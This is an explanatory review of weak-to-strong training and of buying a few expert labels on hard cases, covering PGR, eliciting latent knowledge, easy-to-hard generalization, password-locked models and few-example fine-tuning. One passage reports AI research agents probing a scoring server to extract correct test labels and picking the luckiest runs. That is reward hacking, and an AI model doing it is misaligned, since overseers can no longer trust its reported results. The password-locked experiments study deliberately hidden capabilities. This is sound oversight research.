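# Small sets of trusted labels on hard cases in weak-to-strong training

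## Why a few correct labels on hard cases could matter

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable machine-learning model on labels from a source that is worse at the task than the model could be. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "correct" or "incorrect" for a proposed solution, or a mark for the better of two replies. Developers of chat assistants rely heavily on such labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Once a model writes programs too long and intricate for a rater to check, some ratings will be wrong, mostly on the difficult programs.

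One possible remedy is to pay experts for a small number of correct labels on those difficult cases and add them to the cheap ones. Most of the relevant experiments are based on a setting that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2023.

### The weak-to-strong setting

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) is about how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. The researchers had no such models to study, so they used a small language model in place of the person. They finetuned this weak supervisor (trained it further on one task) with correct labels, then used its predictions on fresh examples as weak labels. They finetuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone, and a second copy of the large model on correct labels only. The second copy's performance is the ceiling, a rough measure of how well the large model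 can do the task.

To score the student, they used the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 72%, and a ceiling model trained only on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 percentage points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. PGR is 0 for a student that reproduces its supervisor's answers, mistakes included, and 1 for a student that matches the ceiling model.

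Burns and colleagues ran this on 22 text-classification datasets, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer. Students almost always beat their supervisors. On the text tasks, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the training objective also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers. On the ChatGPT preferences, plain finetuning recovered only about 10%. Later methods have not fully closed the gap either, and *Trust Functions* (2026) still describes it as persistent.

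Every student in those main experiments learned only from weak labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) points out that Burns and colleagues never tried spending part of the labelling budget on fewer, better labels. These are trusted labels, which are costly, come from an expert or a verified answer, and are treated as correct, though experts make mistakes too.

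### Two rules that fit the same labels

It is a little odd that a student can beat its supervisor, since training rewards it for matching the supervisor's answers. Part of the explanation is that most of the weak labels fit at least two rules, "give the right answer" and "give the answer the supervisor would give". These rules differ only on supervisor errors, the examples where the weak label is wrong.

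*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A second component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and is trained on the answers of people who watch the video. The reporter might learn to answer from the system's information about the vault, as a "direct translator", or to predict what a person would conclude from the video, as a "human simulator". Both give the same answer whenever people interpret the video correctly, so training on those cases cannot distinguish them. But if a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the person watching labels the diamond safe. The human simulator gives the same answer, and training penalises the direct translator for correctly reporting that the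 diamond is gone.

When the weak supervisor gets an example wrong, training on its label favours imitating the supervisor, while training on a trusted label favours answering correctly. A trusted label on an example the supervisor already got right fits both rules equally well, so it doesn't help separate them.

The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the OpenAI experiments on open models, describes the competition between learning the truth and imitating the supervisor in Bayesian terms. The weak labels fit the supervisor's habits better than they fit the truth, because the habits also explain the errors. But pretraining has given the student a prior that favors the true answer over a smaller model's flawed shortcuts. Weak-to-strong training succeeds to the extent that this prior outweighs the evidence from the labels.

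Burns and colleagues found signs that the student only partly resists its supervisor's errors. Suppose a supervisor is right 60% of the time. A student that was always right would agree with it on 60% of examples, so any agreement above that has to come from shared mistakes. In their experiments, plain finetuning often produced agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. On the text tasks, they also tried stopping training when the student scored best against the correct answers. Nobody has those answers in the real problem, but stopping then raised PGR by 15 percentage points over the end of training, because the student had been right more often before it learned the supervisor's errors.

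How much the student learns its supervisor's mistakes depends on whether they have a pattern. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random in a simplified setup, students ended up far more accurate than their labels, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn. When the setup let the student reproduce the supervisor perfectly, it barely improved on the supervisor. In another test, the researchers made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's verdict into every prompt, and average PGR under plain finetuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Consistent with these results, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) show mathematically in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student improves on its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors of its own.

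Systematic errors are the dangerous ones because they recur on similar examples, and more labels from the same source only repeat them. Human errors may well be worse in this respect than those of small models, because models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be able to predict very easily what a person would say. If so, their results overstate how well weak labels work, and the case for adding some labels from another source is stronger than their PGR figures suggest.

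### Counting the errors that trusted labels reach

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 training cases, 20% are hard, meaning that the weak supervisor is unreliable on them. The weak labels are right on all 8,000 easy cases and on 60% of the 2,000 hard ones, so the supervisor makes 800 errors. On the other 9,200 cases, answering correctly and copying the supervisor produce the same label.

The budget covers 200 trusted labels. If they are drawn at random from the whole set, each has an 8% chance of landing on a supervisor error, so about 16 will. If they are drawn at random from the hard cases, each has a 40% chance, so about 80 will. The same money therefore buys five times as many labels that separate the rules.

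The factor of five arises because one in five cases is hard, and it grows as hard cases get rarer. If only 200 of the 10,000 cases were hard, with the same 60% accuracy on them, 200 random labels would catch between one and two of the 80 errors on average. Labelling the 200 hard cases would catch all 80. All this assumes that somebody can identify the hard cases before labelling them, which is a problem of its own.

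The 120 trusted labels that agree with the supervisor cannot separate the two rules, but they do exclude another rule the student might learn, which is to contradict the supervisor on anything that looks difficult. That rule would perfectly fit a set in which an expert had labelled only the supervisor's known errors.

Even after the expert corrects 80 errors, 720 wrong labels remain in the training data. If every label has equal influence, those that favour imitation still outnumber those that favour the honest rule by nine to one (with random labelling, 784 to 16). A small trusted set can therefore work only if the student's prior favours the honest rule or the training procedure gives trusted labels more influence than weak ones. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about a student that already favours the honest rule. A handful of bad examples might then determine which rule it learns,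 and they suggest finding the examples with the most influence on the outcome and either discarding them or relabelling them more carefully.

The vault argument also implies a limit on what trusted labels can do. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the watchers, and then supplies the labels, so that the reporter gets correct answers on scenes that look fine on camera. These labels rule out a reporter that simulates the watchers, but not one that simulates a better-informed human who patiently checks every trick a person could have thought of. Such a reporter would pass the whole training set and still miss tampering that no human understands. The argument concerns the worst case and no experiment backs it, but it implies that trusted labels can rule out a reporter that answers as the weak supervisor would, not one that answers as the expert would.

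### Hard for whom

"Hard" in the example meant hard for the weak supervisor. Cases can also be hard for the student or for the expert, and these three sets of cases overlap less than one might expect.

A question from the US medical licensing exam that many medical students get wrong is hard for a supervisor with a medical student's knowledge, but it may be easy for the model being trained. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 language models with the results of real test-takers on medical, reading and mathematics questions, and found that items difficult for people were frequently trivial for the models. Trusted labels are promising in such cases because the model may already be able to answer correctly, with the weak label as the obstacle.

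Burns and colleagues mention that chess puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and the reverse, so a puzzle's rating among human players is an imperfect guide to how hard it will be for a model. When ordinary players solve a puzzle at once but the student model gets it wrong, the weak label may be perfectly good, and then a second label from an expert adds nothing.

Mallen and Belrose use code with a subtle security hole as their example of something extremely expensive to label well, especially when the hole is unlike any known before. Such code is hard for experts to judge, so a "trusted" label on it deserves less trust than usual.

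One kind of difficulty may be a poor substitute for another, so we should be cautious about, for instance, choosing cases for experts by what the models get wrong. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) looked for signals of difficulty in the internal activations of 60 models and found that human ratings were much easier to read off than difficulty estimated from models' own performance. As one small mathematics model improved during reinforcement learning, the signal for human ratings grew stronger and the signal for model-based difficulty degraded. The usual weak-to-strong experiment mostly avoids this problem because supervisor and student are both language models and may well struggle with similar things, which is not necessarily true when the supervisor is human.

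### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

Eighty corrections could matter against 720 errors if the student can already do much of what the task requires. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor doesn't need to teach the task and only has to get the model to use what it knows, which is called elicitation. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making behaviour that the model can already reach more likely, and creation, or teaching, as widening the set of behaviours it can reach.

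A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so 200 of them carry at most 200 bits. That is more than enough to choose between two rules the student already has, but far too little to teach it a subject like organic chemistry.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a measurement. Go through the training labels in order and, before the model trains on each one, record its loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode that label given the model's current predictions. Add these up over all *n* labels. Then subtract what *n* new examples would cost under the finished model:

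EDL = (sum of the losses, each taken before training on that label) − *n* × (average test loss of the finished model)

The remainder, called the excess description length (EDL), is the predictive information the model has learned from the labels. For example, a model might train on 100 yes-or-no labels and start by guessing, at one bit per label. Its EDL is 1 bit if it learns the right rule from the first label and makes no more mistakes, and 50 bits if it keeps guessing for 50 labels before learning the rule. We would expect the first result if the model already had the ability before training.

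Donoway and colleagues note that a model's behaviour before training may not reveal whether an ability is latent or absent. A model that fails on the hard cases might therefore need one well-placed label or ten thousand. They also show that structure learned on rare inputs adds proportionally little to average performance, so a real improvement on hard cases can leave an overall score almost unchanged.

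In the original OpenAI experiments, Burns and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations without changing the model. Fitted with correct labels on the large model before any finetuning, the probe reached 72% accuracy on average, against 82% for full finetuning on correct labels. When they first finetuned the model on weak labels and then fitted the probe with correct ones, it reached 78%. Training on flawed labels had apparently made the right answer easier to find inside the model, even though the flaws still affected the model's own answers. It seems natural, then, to finetune on many weak labels and fit the probe with a few trusted ones. However, Burns and colleagues did not test how few trusted labels would be enough, and they did not single out hard cases.

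### How far the effect could reach

In the example above, the expert corrected 80 of the supervisor's 800 errors. Suppose the student is then tested on 10,000 new cases of the same kind, where the supervisor would score 92% and the ceiling is 100%. If the student learned the 80 corrections as isolated exceptions and otherwise answers like the supervisor, it scores 92% and PGR is 0, even though it gets every case the expert labelled right. If a quarter of the supervisor's errors share one cause, and the corrections taught the student to avoid those errors, it scores 94% and PGR is 0.25. If the corrections led the student to drop the supervisor's rule altogether, and it gets right all 800 new cases that the supervisor would get wrong, it scores 100% and PGR is 1. The expert's labels cost the same in all three scenarios, so their value depends on how far their effect extends beyond the cases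 the expert labelled.

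## Testing whether weak labels or easy labels are enough

Expert labels on hard cases are worth buying only if cheaper labels don't train the student well enough. A developer could train on weak labels alone and rely on the student to avoid copying the supervisor's errors. Alternatively, the developer could train only on easy cases, which ordinary annotators can label correctly, and rely on easy-to-hard generalization, meaning that the student improves on hard cases too.

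To compare weak labels with easy labels, the developer trains one copy of the student on each, then scores both copies and the untrained student on a few hundred hard cases with trusted labels. The untrained student is a useful baseline because a capable model may already do well with a good prompt. The test should include only hard cases, because an improvement on them may hardly change a score averaged over all cases.

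### Weak labels alone

Burns and colleagues recovered only about 10% of the gap on ChatGPT preferences with plain finetuning, but in April 2026 Anthropic reported a far higher figure on a similar task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as research agents. Each could devise and test its own training methods and share its findings with the others. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The student predicted which of two chat replies people prefer, and its test data came partly from the same datasets as the training data and partly from different ones.

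Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, which took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000. Taken at face value, a PGR of 0.97 means that adding expert labels could improve the result very little.

But correct labels contributed to that result. The agents could not see them, but they could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that compared them with the correct labels and returned the PGR. An agent could try many variants and keep whichever scored best. Some trained the same method from many random starting points, picked the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Agents also found that they could work out the correct label for a test example by changing only their answer to that example and checking whether the score went up. They did this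 for the five examples they were least sure about, much as a developer might pay an expert to label hard cases.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, says that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task. But choosing methods by their score was part of the design, and a developer whose supervisor can't judge the hard cases has no server to provide those scores. The 0.97 is good evidence that weak labels can be enough on this task with the right training method, but much weaker evidence that anyone could find that method without trusted labels.

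Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging solutions to mathematics problems and judging code. They let themselves tune settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. Code is the more relevant task here because some of its test problems are harder than those in the training set.

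The second method failed on code because it leans heavily on the student's own answers before training, and those were much weaker on code than on mathematics. Another of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, shows how this dependence works. The untrained student first states its own preference between the two replies, under several prompts and in both orders. The method then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on examples of that kind, judging by features such as the supervisor's confidence, and combines the two using Bayes' rule:

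P(answer given the weak label) ∝ P(weak label given the answer) × P(answer according to the student)

Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, the supervisor picks B, and the supervisor is right on 60% of such examples. A gets 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and B gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the corrected label gives A a probability of about 61%. The student trains on the corrected labels, its new predictions replace its old ones in the formula, and the cycle runs a second time.

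No correct label enters the calculation. But if the student starts at 50%, the formula returns the supervisor's choice and corrects nothing. Something similar happened when the team tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise, and Wen and colleagues report that the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B. Anthropic's shorter account calls the method tried on Sonnet 4 the agents' "most effective", but the technical post identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. If the technical post is right, the Sonnet 4 trial is not evidence for or against the method that scored 0.97.

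Weak labels can also do harm. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that when the test data differ from the training data, plain weak-to-strong training often leaves the student worse than its supervisors, which makes PGR negative. The hard cases that turn up after deployment may well differ from those in the training set. Their method uses several weak supervisors and learns during training how much weight to give each one. It beat the alternatives by more than 30% on the shifted tasks, but a developer with a single supervisor can't use it.

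### Which supervisor errors survive training

An average score doesn't show which errors the student has corrected. The theory by Lang and colleagues, mentioned briefly in the previous section, helps explain which errors a student can correct. It defines neighbours as examples so similar that a sensible student should treat them alike, such as two paraphrases of the same review. If a wrongly labelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, a student that treats neighbours alike can fit the wrong label only by getting the neighbours wrong too, so it does better to ignore that label. But if the neighbours of wrongly labelled examples are mostly wrongly labelled themselves, the student can fit all the wrong labels while still treating neighbours alike.

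The theorem makes this precise for a group of examples that share the same correct answer:

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + R × 2α/(1 − 2α)

Here α is the supervisor's error rate, which must be below one half, and D is the share of weak labels the student disagrees with. R is the share of examples on which the student is inconsistent, meaning that it gives some neighbour a different answer. The expansion c measures how widely the correctly labelled examples neighbour the wrongly labelled ones. The expansion condition applies to every sufficiently large set of correctly labelled examples on which the student could be both right and consistent. If such a set contains half of all the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include at least a share c/2 of the wrongly labelled ones. The bound also requires the student to fit the weak labels reasonably well.

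Suppose there are two possible answers, the supervisor is wrong on 20% of examples, and a perfectly consistent student disagrees with 20% of the weak labels. Those disagreements could all be corrections or all be new mistakes. If c is 0, the bound on the student's error rate is 40%, which allows them all to be new mistakes. If c is 1, the bound falls to 10%, so the student must have corrected at least three quarters of the supervisor's errors.

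Lang and colleagues tried this on film reviews. Their weak supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representation of the text. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student only 4%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. Measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. This fits the theory, but two classes in one dataset are limited evidence.

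On positive reviews, the student disagreed with 29% of the weak labels, so it did not simply copy the rule. The published figures are the worst of five training runs, but if they all came from the same run, the student corrected about two fifths of the rule's errors and made slightly more new errors than it corrected. The error rate can therefore stay about the same even when the student corrects many errors, so a developer should look at individual answers as well as the overall error rate.

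Errors are most likely to survive where nearly every weak label is wrong. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know about some kind of security hole might pass every program that contains it. The nearest neighbours of each flawed program would then be other flawed programs with the same wrong label, so the student could learn to pass them all without contradicting any correct label. Expert labels seem most valuable in such places, but the theory is of limited help in finding these places because estimating c requires knowing which weak labels are wrong. Even with that knowledge, Lang and colleagues found no practical way to compute c exactly and used a rough search instead.

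*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concludes that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from, because a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. A developer who changes either the supervisor or the student should therefore repeat the weak-label test.

The film-review experiment also covered reviews that the rule could not label, usually because neither word appeared. The student never trained on these reviews, yet it got only 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones wrong. A student can evidently learn something about cases that its supervisor doesn't label, which suggests leaving out the hard cases and making sure that the labels on the rest are correct.

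### Correct labels on easy cases

The best-known evidence for easy labels comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They trained models on easy questions only and tested them on hard ones. To score the result, they used the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions, for a model trained on easy questions, one trained on hard questions and one with no training on the task. Suppose the untrained model answers 50% of the hard questions correctly, and training raises this to 58% with easy questions or 60% with hard ones. SGR is then 8/10, or 80%. PGR measures gains from the weak supervisor's score, while SGR measures them from the student's own score before training. Hase and colleagues prefer SGR's baseline because an untrained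 strong model may already be far better than a trained weak one.

Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the questions ranged from third-grade science to college physics. They sorted the questions by six human measures of difficulty, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps, and by one based on how models perform. They trained the model by putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, or by fitting the model or a small classifier to 160 examples. SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. On the science questions and the high-school and college STEM questions, easy examples in the prompt worked as well as hard ones.

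Hase and colleagues interpret this as eliciting what the model already knows about the hard questions. They also tried prompts with trivially simple questions in the same format. Performance depended on how hard the examples were, so the model was learning more than the format.

They then argue that easy labels can be the better buy even when only hard questions matter. Assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, they compared small classifiers trained on sets of equal cost, and the easy set gave better results more often than not. They also assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often. On the high-school and college questions, easy labels gave better results once the error rates reached 10% for easy labels and 20% for hard ones. Such error rates are realistic, since physics PhDs and PhD students can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised problems wrong.

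These comparisons test easy labels against hard ones, so an SGR of 90% doesn't show how much a few hundred hard labels would help a developer who already has thousands of easy ones. The reference model also trained on at most 160 hard examples. With thousands, it might have scored higher, which would have lowered the easy-trained model's SGR. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that some test questions may have been in the models' pretraining data, in which case the easy examples might only have prompted the models to recall memorised answers.

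Their own results also suggest that the difficulty gap between the prompt questions and the test questions matters. On college STEM questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade science questions in the prompt and 57% with third-grade ones.

### Reward models trained on easy problems

Judging a solution is often easier than producing one, so a model that judges solutions might generalize to hard problems better than one that writes them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on competition mathematics. They treated levels 1 to 3 of a five-level problem set as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They used the easy levels to train generators, which write solutions, and reward models, which score them. Their best reward models judged both each step and the final answer.

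Leaving the hard levels out of fine-tuning made only a modest difference to the generators' accuracy. The largest drop was from 35.4% to 32.2% of all test problems, for a model with 34 billion parameters. The reward models were more useful, because sampling many solutions to each problem and weighting each one's vote by its reward score beat a simple majority vote, especially on harder problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter generator reached 52.5% using this weighted vote.

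The gains were smaller when the reward model guided reinforcement learning. Here are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters, in percent of problems solved:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on solutions to easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on all problems with the easy-trained reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
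| Fine-tuning on solutions to all problems | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |

The second row beats the third even though people supervised only the easy problems, as Sun and colleagues emphasise. But most of its improvement over the first row is on easy problems. On hard problems it gains 1.1 points, or about three of the roughly 260 in the test. A different reinforcement-learning algorithm, also run on all the problems, lowered the score on hard problems to 10.7%. Training on correct solutions to hard problems, as in the third row, doesn't seem to have helped with them either. The model may have been too weak for hard problems, in which case no kind of label would have made much difference.

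On programming problems, the reward model did help with harder cases. A 34-billion-parameter code model trained on introductory problems fully solved 3.3% of interview-level problems when it wrote one program for each. It solved 10.7% when it wrote 16 programs for each and a reward model, also trained on introductory problems, picked one. So a developer who can generate many answers per problem should test an easy-trained reward model as well as a student fine-tuned directly on easy answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) offers some support from a newer experiment. Training on easier instances improved results on harder ones with every method except plain fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did best.

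### When the gap in difficulty grows

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, came to a much less encouraging conclusion. They measured difficulty with the Rasch model, which examiners use to estimate how hard questions are and how able students are. They treated language models as the students:

P(model *j* answers question *i* correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

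Here θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 88% when ability is two units above difficulty and falls to 12% when it is two units below. Kordi and colleagues estimated both quantities from public test results for more than 4,000 models on each dataset.

They then sorted each of six datasets into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned a model on the correct answers in one bin, tested it on the other nine, and repeated this for every bin and for seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Gains shrank as the difference in difficulty between the training and test bins grew. When the difference was large, the model sometimes did worse than it had before fine-tuning. On a broad test of academic knowledge, for example, training on the easiest bin helped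 with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

On grade-school mathematics, the Qwen models generalized moderately well, while the Llama models mostly didn't. On the science questions, hardly any training bin improved performance on any test bin.

Some of this weakness may come from small training sets, since the bins hold only about 76 to 1,200 examples. Kordi and colleagues left two other datasets out of their main results because models showed no meaningful learning from fewer than 55 examples per bin, and 76 isn't much more. They also could not test a model on the bin it had trained on, so they have no direct equivalent of the hard-trained model in SGR. When easy training fails to help on the hardest bin, it is therefore hard to know whether hard training would have done better.

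All seven models had already had instruction training, and fine-tuning can also damage such models. On competition mathematics, training on the dataset's own solutions made every model much worse, until the researchers replaced those solutions with correct ones written by models. This damage could explain some of the scores below the untrained model's. It doesn't explain why nearby bins did better than distant ones, so the effect of distance is probably real.

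### Why the studies disagree

Hase and colleagues relied mostly on human measures of difficulty, which barely track what models find difficult. Kordi and colleagues compared human and model difficulty using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Most correlations were weaker than 0.3. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in competition mathematics. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 in grade-school mathematics but −0.08 in competition mathematics. The hardest bin for models included a third-grade question about the effect of pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving, while the easiest included an eighth-grade question about dams.

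After easy training, a student can therefore do well on many questions that people find hard without having to generalize far.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues found much the same with their model-based measure. But there they compared only the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%. When questions are split into only two or three broad groups, the hard group mixes questions just beyond the training data with others far beyond it, so the average can be good even if the model fails on the furthest ones. Using ten bins makes such a failure visible, but the training sets are much smaller.

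The two studies also started from different models. Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model that had not yet learned to answer questions in a conversational format, so a few easy examples could bring out a lot of what it already knew. The instruction-tuned models that Kordi and colleagues used had probably already gained much of that benefit. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it would explain some of the near-zero gains.

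A developer with human supervisors can use difficulty for humans to estimate roughly where the weak labels will be wrong, and difficulty for the student to estimate how far the student must generalize from easy labels. Easy labels alone are most likely to be enough for cases that are hard for people but easy for the student. For cases that are hard for both, the results of Kordi and colleagues are the better guide, and they give little reason to expect easy labels to be enough.

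### Deciding whether to buy hard labels

The developer should first decide how accurate the student has to be on hard cases, then have experts label a random sample of those cases for testing. If either the student trained on weak labels or the one trained on easy labels reaches that accuracy, the developer doesn't need to buy hard labels for training. If both fall clearly short, the developer should run a small trial in which another copy of the student also trains on some trusted hard labels. Buying more makes sense only if that copy does better on hard cases it has not seen.

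The test should break down results by how difficult the cases are for the student, for example by how often the untrained model gets them right over repeated attempts. Otherwise, an average that meets the target could hide a group of very hard cases on which weak labels and easy labels both fail.

Small differences in test scores won't mean much. If a student gets 80% of 200 test cases right, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, so a shortfall of three points could easily be chance. Comparing two students on the same cases narrows the margin somewhat. If the developer tries many methods and picks the one with the best score, that score will overstate how well the method works, as it may have for Anthropic's agents. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen method on a second set of trusted labels that nobody looks at until the choice is final.

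The trial with trusted labels on hard cases is necessary because those labels may also fail where weak or easy labels have failed. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table above did no better on hard mathematics after training on correct solutions to hard problems. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) similarly reports that, for models of up to 3 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on only the easier problems matched training on the full set.

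Passing the test is not conclusive either, because the test can only include hard cases that an expert can label. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that easy labels may also fail when some other feature of the data stands out more than the truth does. A test set without such features would not reveal this problem.

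## How few labels can change a strong model's behaviour

A small trial of trusted labels on hard cases is informative only if a few examples can change how a strong model behaves across a whole task. Several experiments suggest that they can. In one, a single demonstration restored most of a hidden skill, and in another, training on one mathematics problem doubled a model's test score. But these models could already do much of the task, and random rewards have sometimes worked nearly as well as correct ones.

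### Restoring a hidden skill

It is hard to tell whether a model lacks a skill or just isn't using it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding skills that a model already had. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned this locked model on good answers, without the password, and measured how much of the skill came back.

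Without the password, the locked model is much like a student that has learned to copy its weak supervisor. On code and competition mathematics, one good demonstration from GPT-4 was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. On multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise. Trusted labels are often just "correct" or "incorrect", so a few hundred is the more realistic figure for them.

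Training on one hidden skill also restored others. When all 512 demonstrations came from one branch of mathematics, or from one level of difficulty, performance on the rest of the mathematics problems recovered fully. Recovery also spread between mathematics and code and, less evenly, between academic subjects. It occurred even when each domain had its own password, although the locks were weaker in that version, especially when the domains were hard to tell apart, as difficulty levels are.

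When trained on answers from Llama 7B, which made many mistakes, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below its hidden level, no matter how many answers the training included.

These skills were probably easier to bring back than most, because the researchers had trained the model to perform well with the password, so good answers were already prominent among its possible outputs. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a model may need many more examples when good answers are less prominent. In a toy task, small models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned it in later fine-tuning.

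### A few hundred worked solutions

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a large effect without hiding anything first. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Its score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems. When they instead trained the original model on 100,000 less carefully chosen solutions, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%.

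To see how much the result depended on earlier training, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 solutions. This older model has the same architecture and size, but its pretraining data was poorer, particularly in mathematics and code. It scored only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500.

Unlike ordinary labels, the 817 solutions each contained a full chain of reasoning, and stronger models such as DeepSeek R1 had written many of them. Ye and colleagues compared solutions of different quality on 500 of the problems. Training on the clearest and most thoroughly checked solutions gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the barest. It also made the model write longer answers, with more words like "wait" and "maybe" that signal second thoughts. The model seems to have picked up a habit of working longer and checking itself, which it would not learn from an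 expert who supplies only a verdict.

Harder problems also helped. Training on 500 past AIME problems brought the AIME score to 51.5%, about 16 points above the score from training on 500 easy competition problems. But the harder problems came from the same exam used for testing, so their difficulty may not fully explain the gap.

### Practice on a single problem

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training uses the label only to check the final answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut the training set to one problem. At each step, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempted the problem 1,024 times, and training reinforced the attempts that ended in the labelled answer. The model's MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, close to the 75.2% it reached when trained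 on 1,209 problems including this one.

The problem asks how fast the wind must blow to exert a certain pressure on a sail, and the last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. Before training, the model usually got everything right up to that step, and 57.8% of its attempts gave 12.7 or 12.70 as the final answer. The label was 12.8, which is slightly wrong. The model can't have learned much mathematics from this problem. Before step 100 it was already giving the labelled answer almost every time, yet its test scores kept improving for more than a thousand steps.

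Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format, since the untrained model sometimes failed to state a final answer. Wang and colleagues think this explains most of the improvement for some training problems, though not for the sail problem. The gain was much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from another family, which went from 40.8% to 45.8% when trained on the sail problem alone. Training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%.

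The model almost never earned a reward on two of the training problems, one because its label was wrong and the other because it was too difficult. Training on these problems produced the smallest gains, 18 and 9 points. Greenblatt and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to unlock hidden skills with rewards instead of demonstrations. Rewards recovered most of the hidden coding skill but worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. A correct final answer may therefore be of little use in this kind of training if the problem is too hard for the student as well as the supervisor.

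Wang and colleagues also changed the label on the sail problem and trained the model again each time:

| Label | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| 12.8, the original label | 74.8 | 17.5 |
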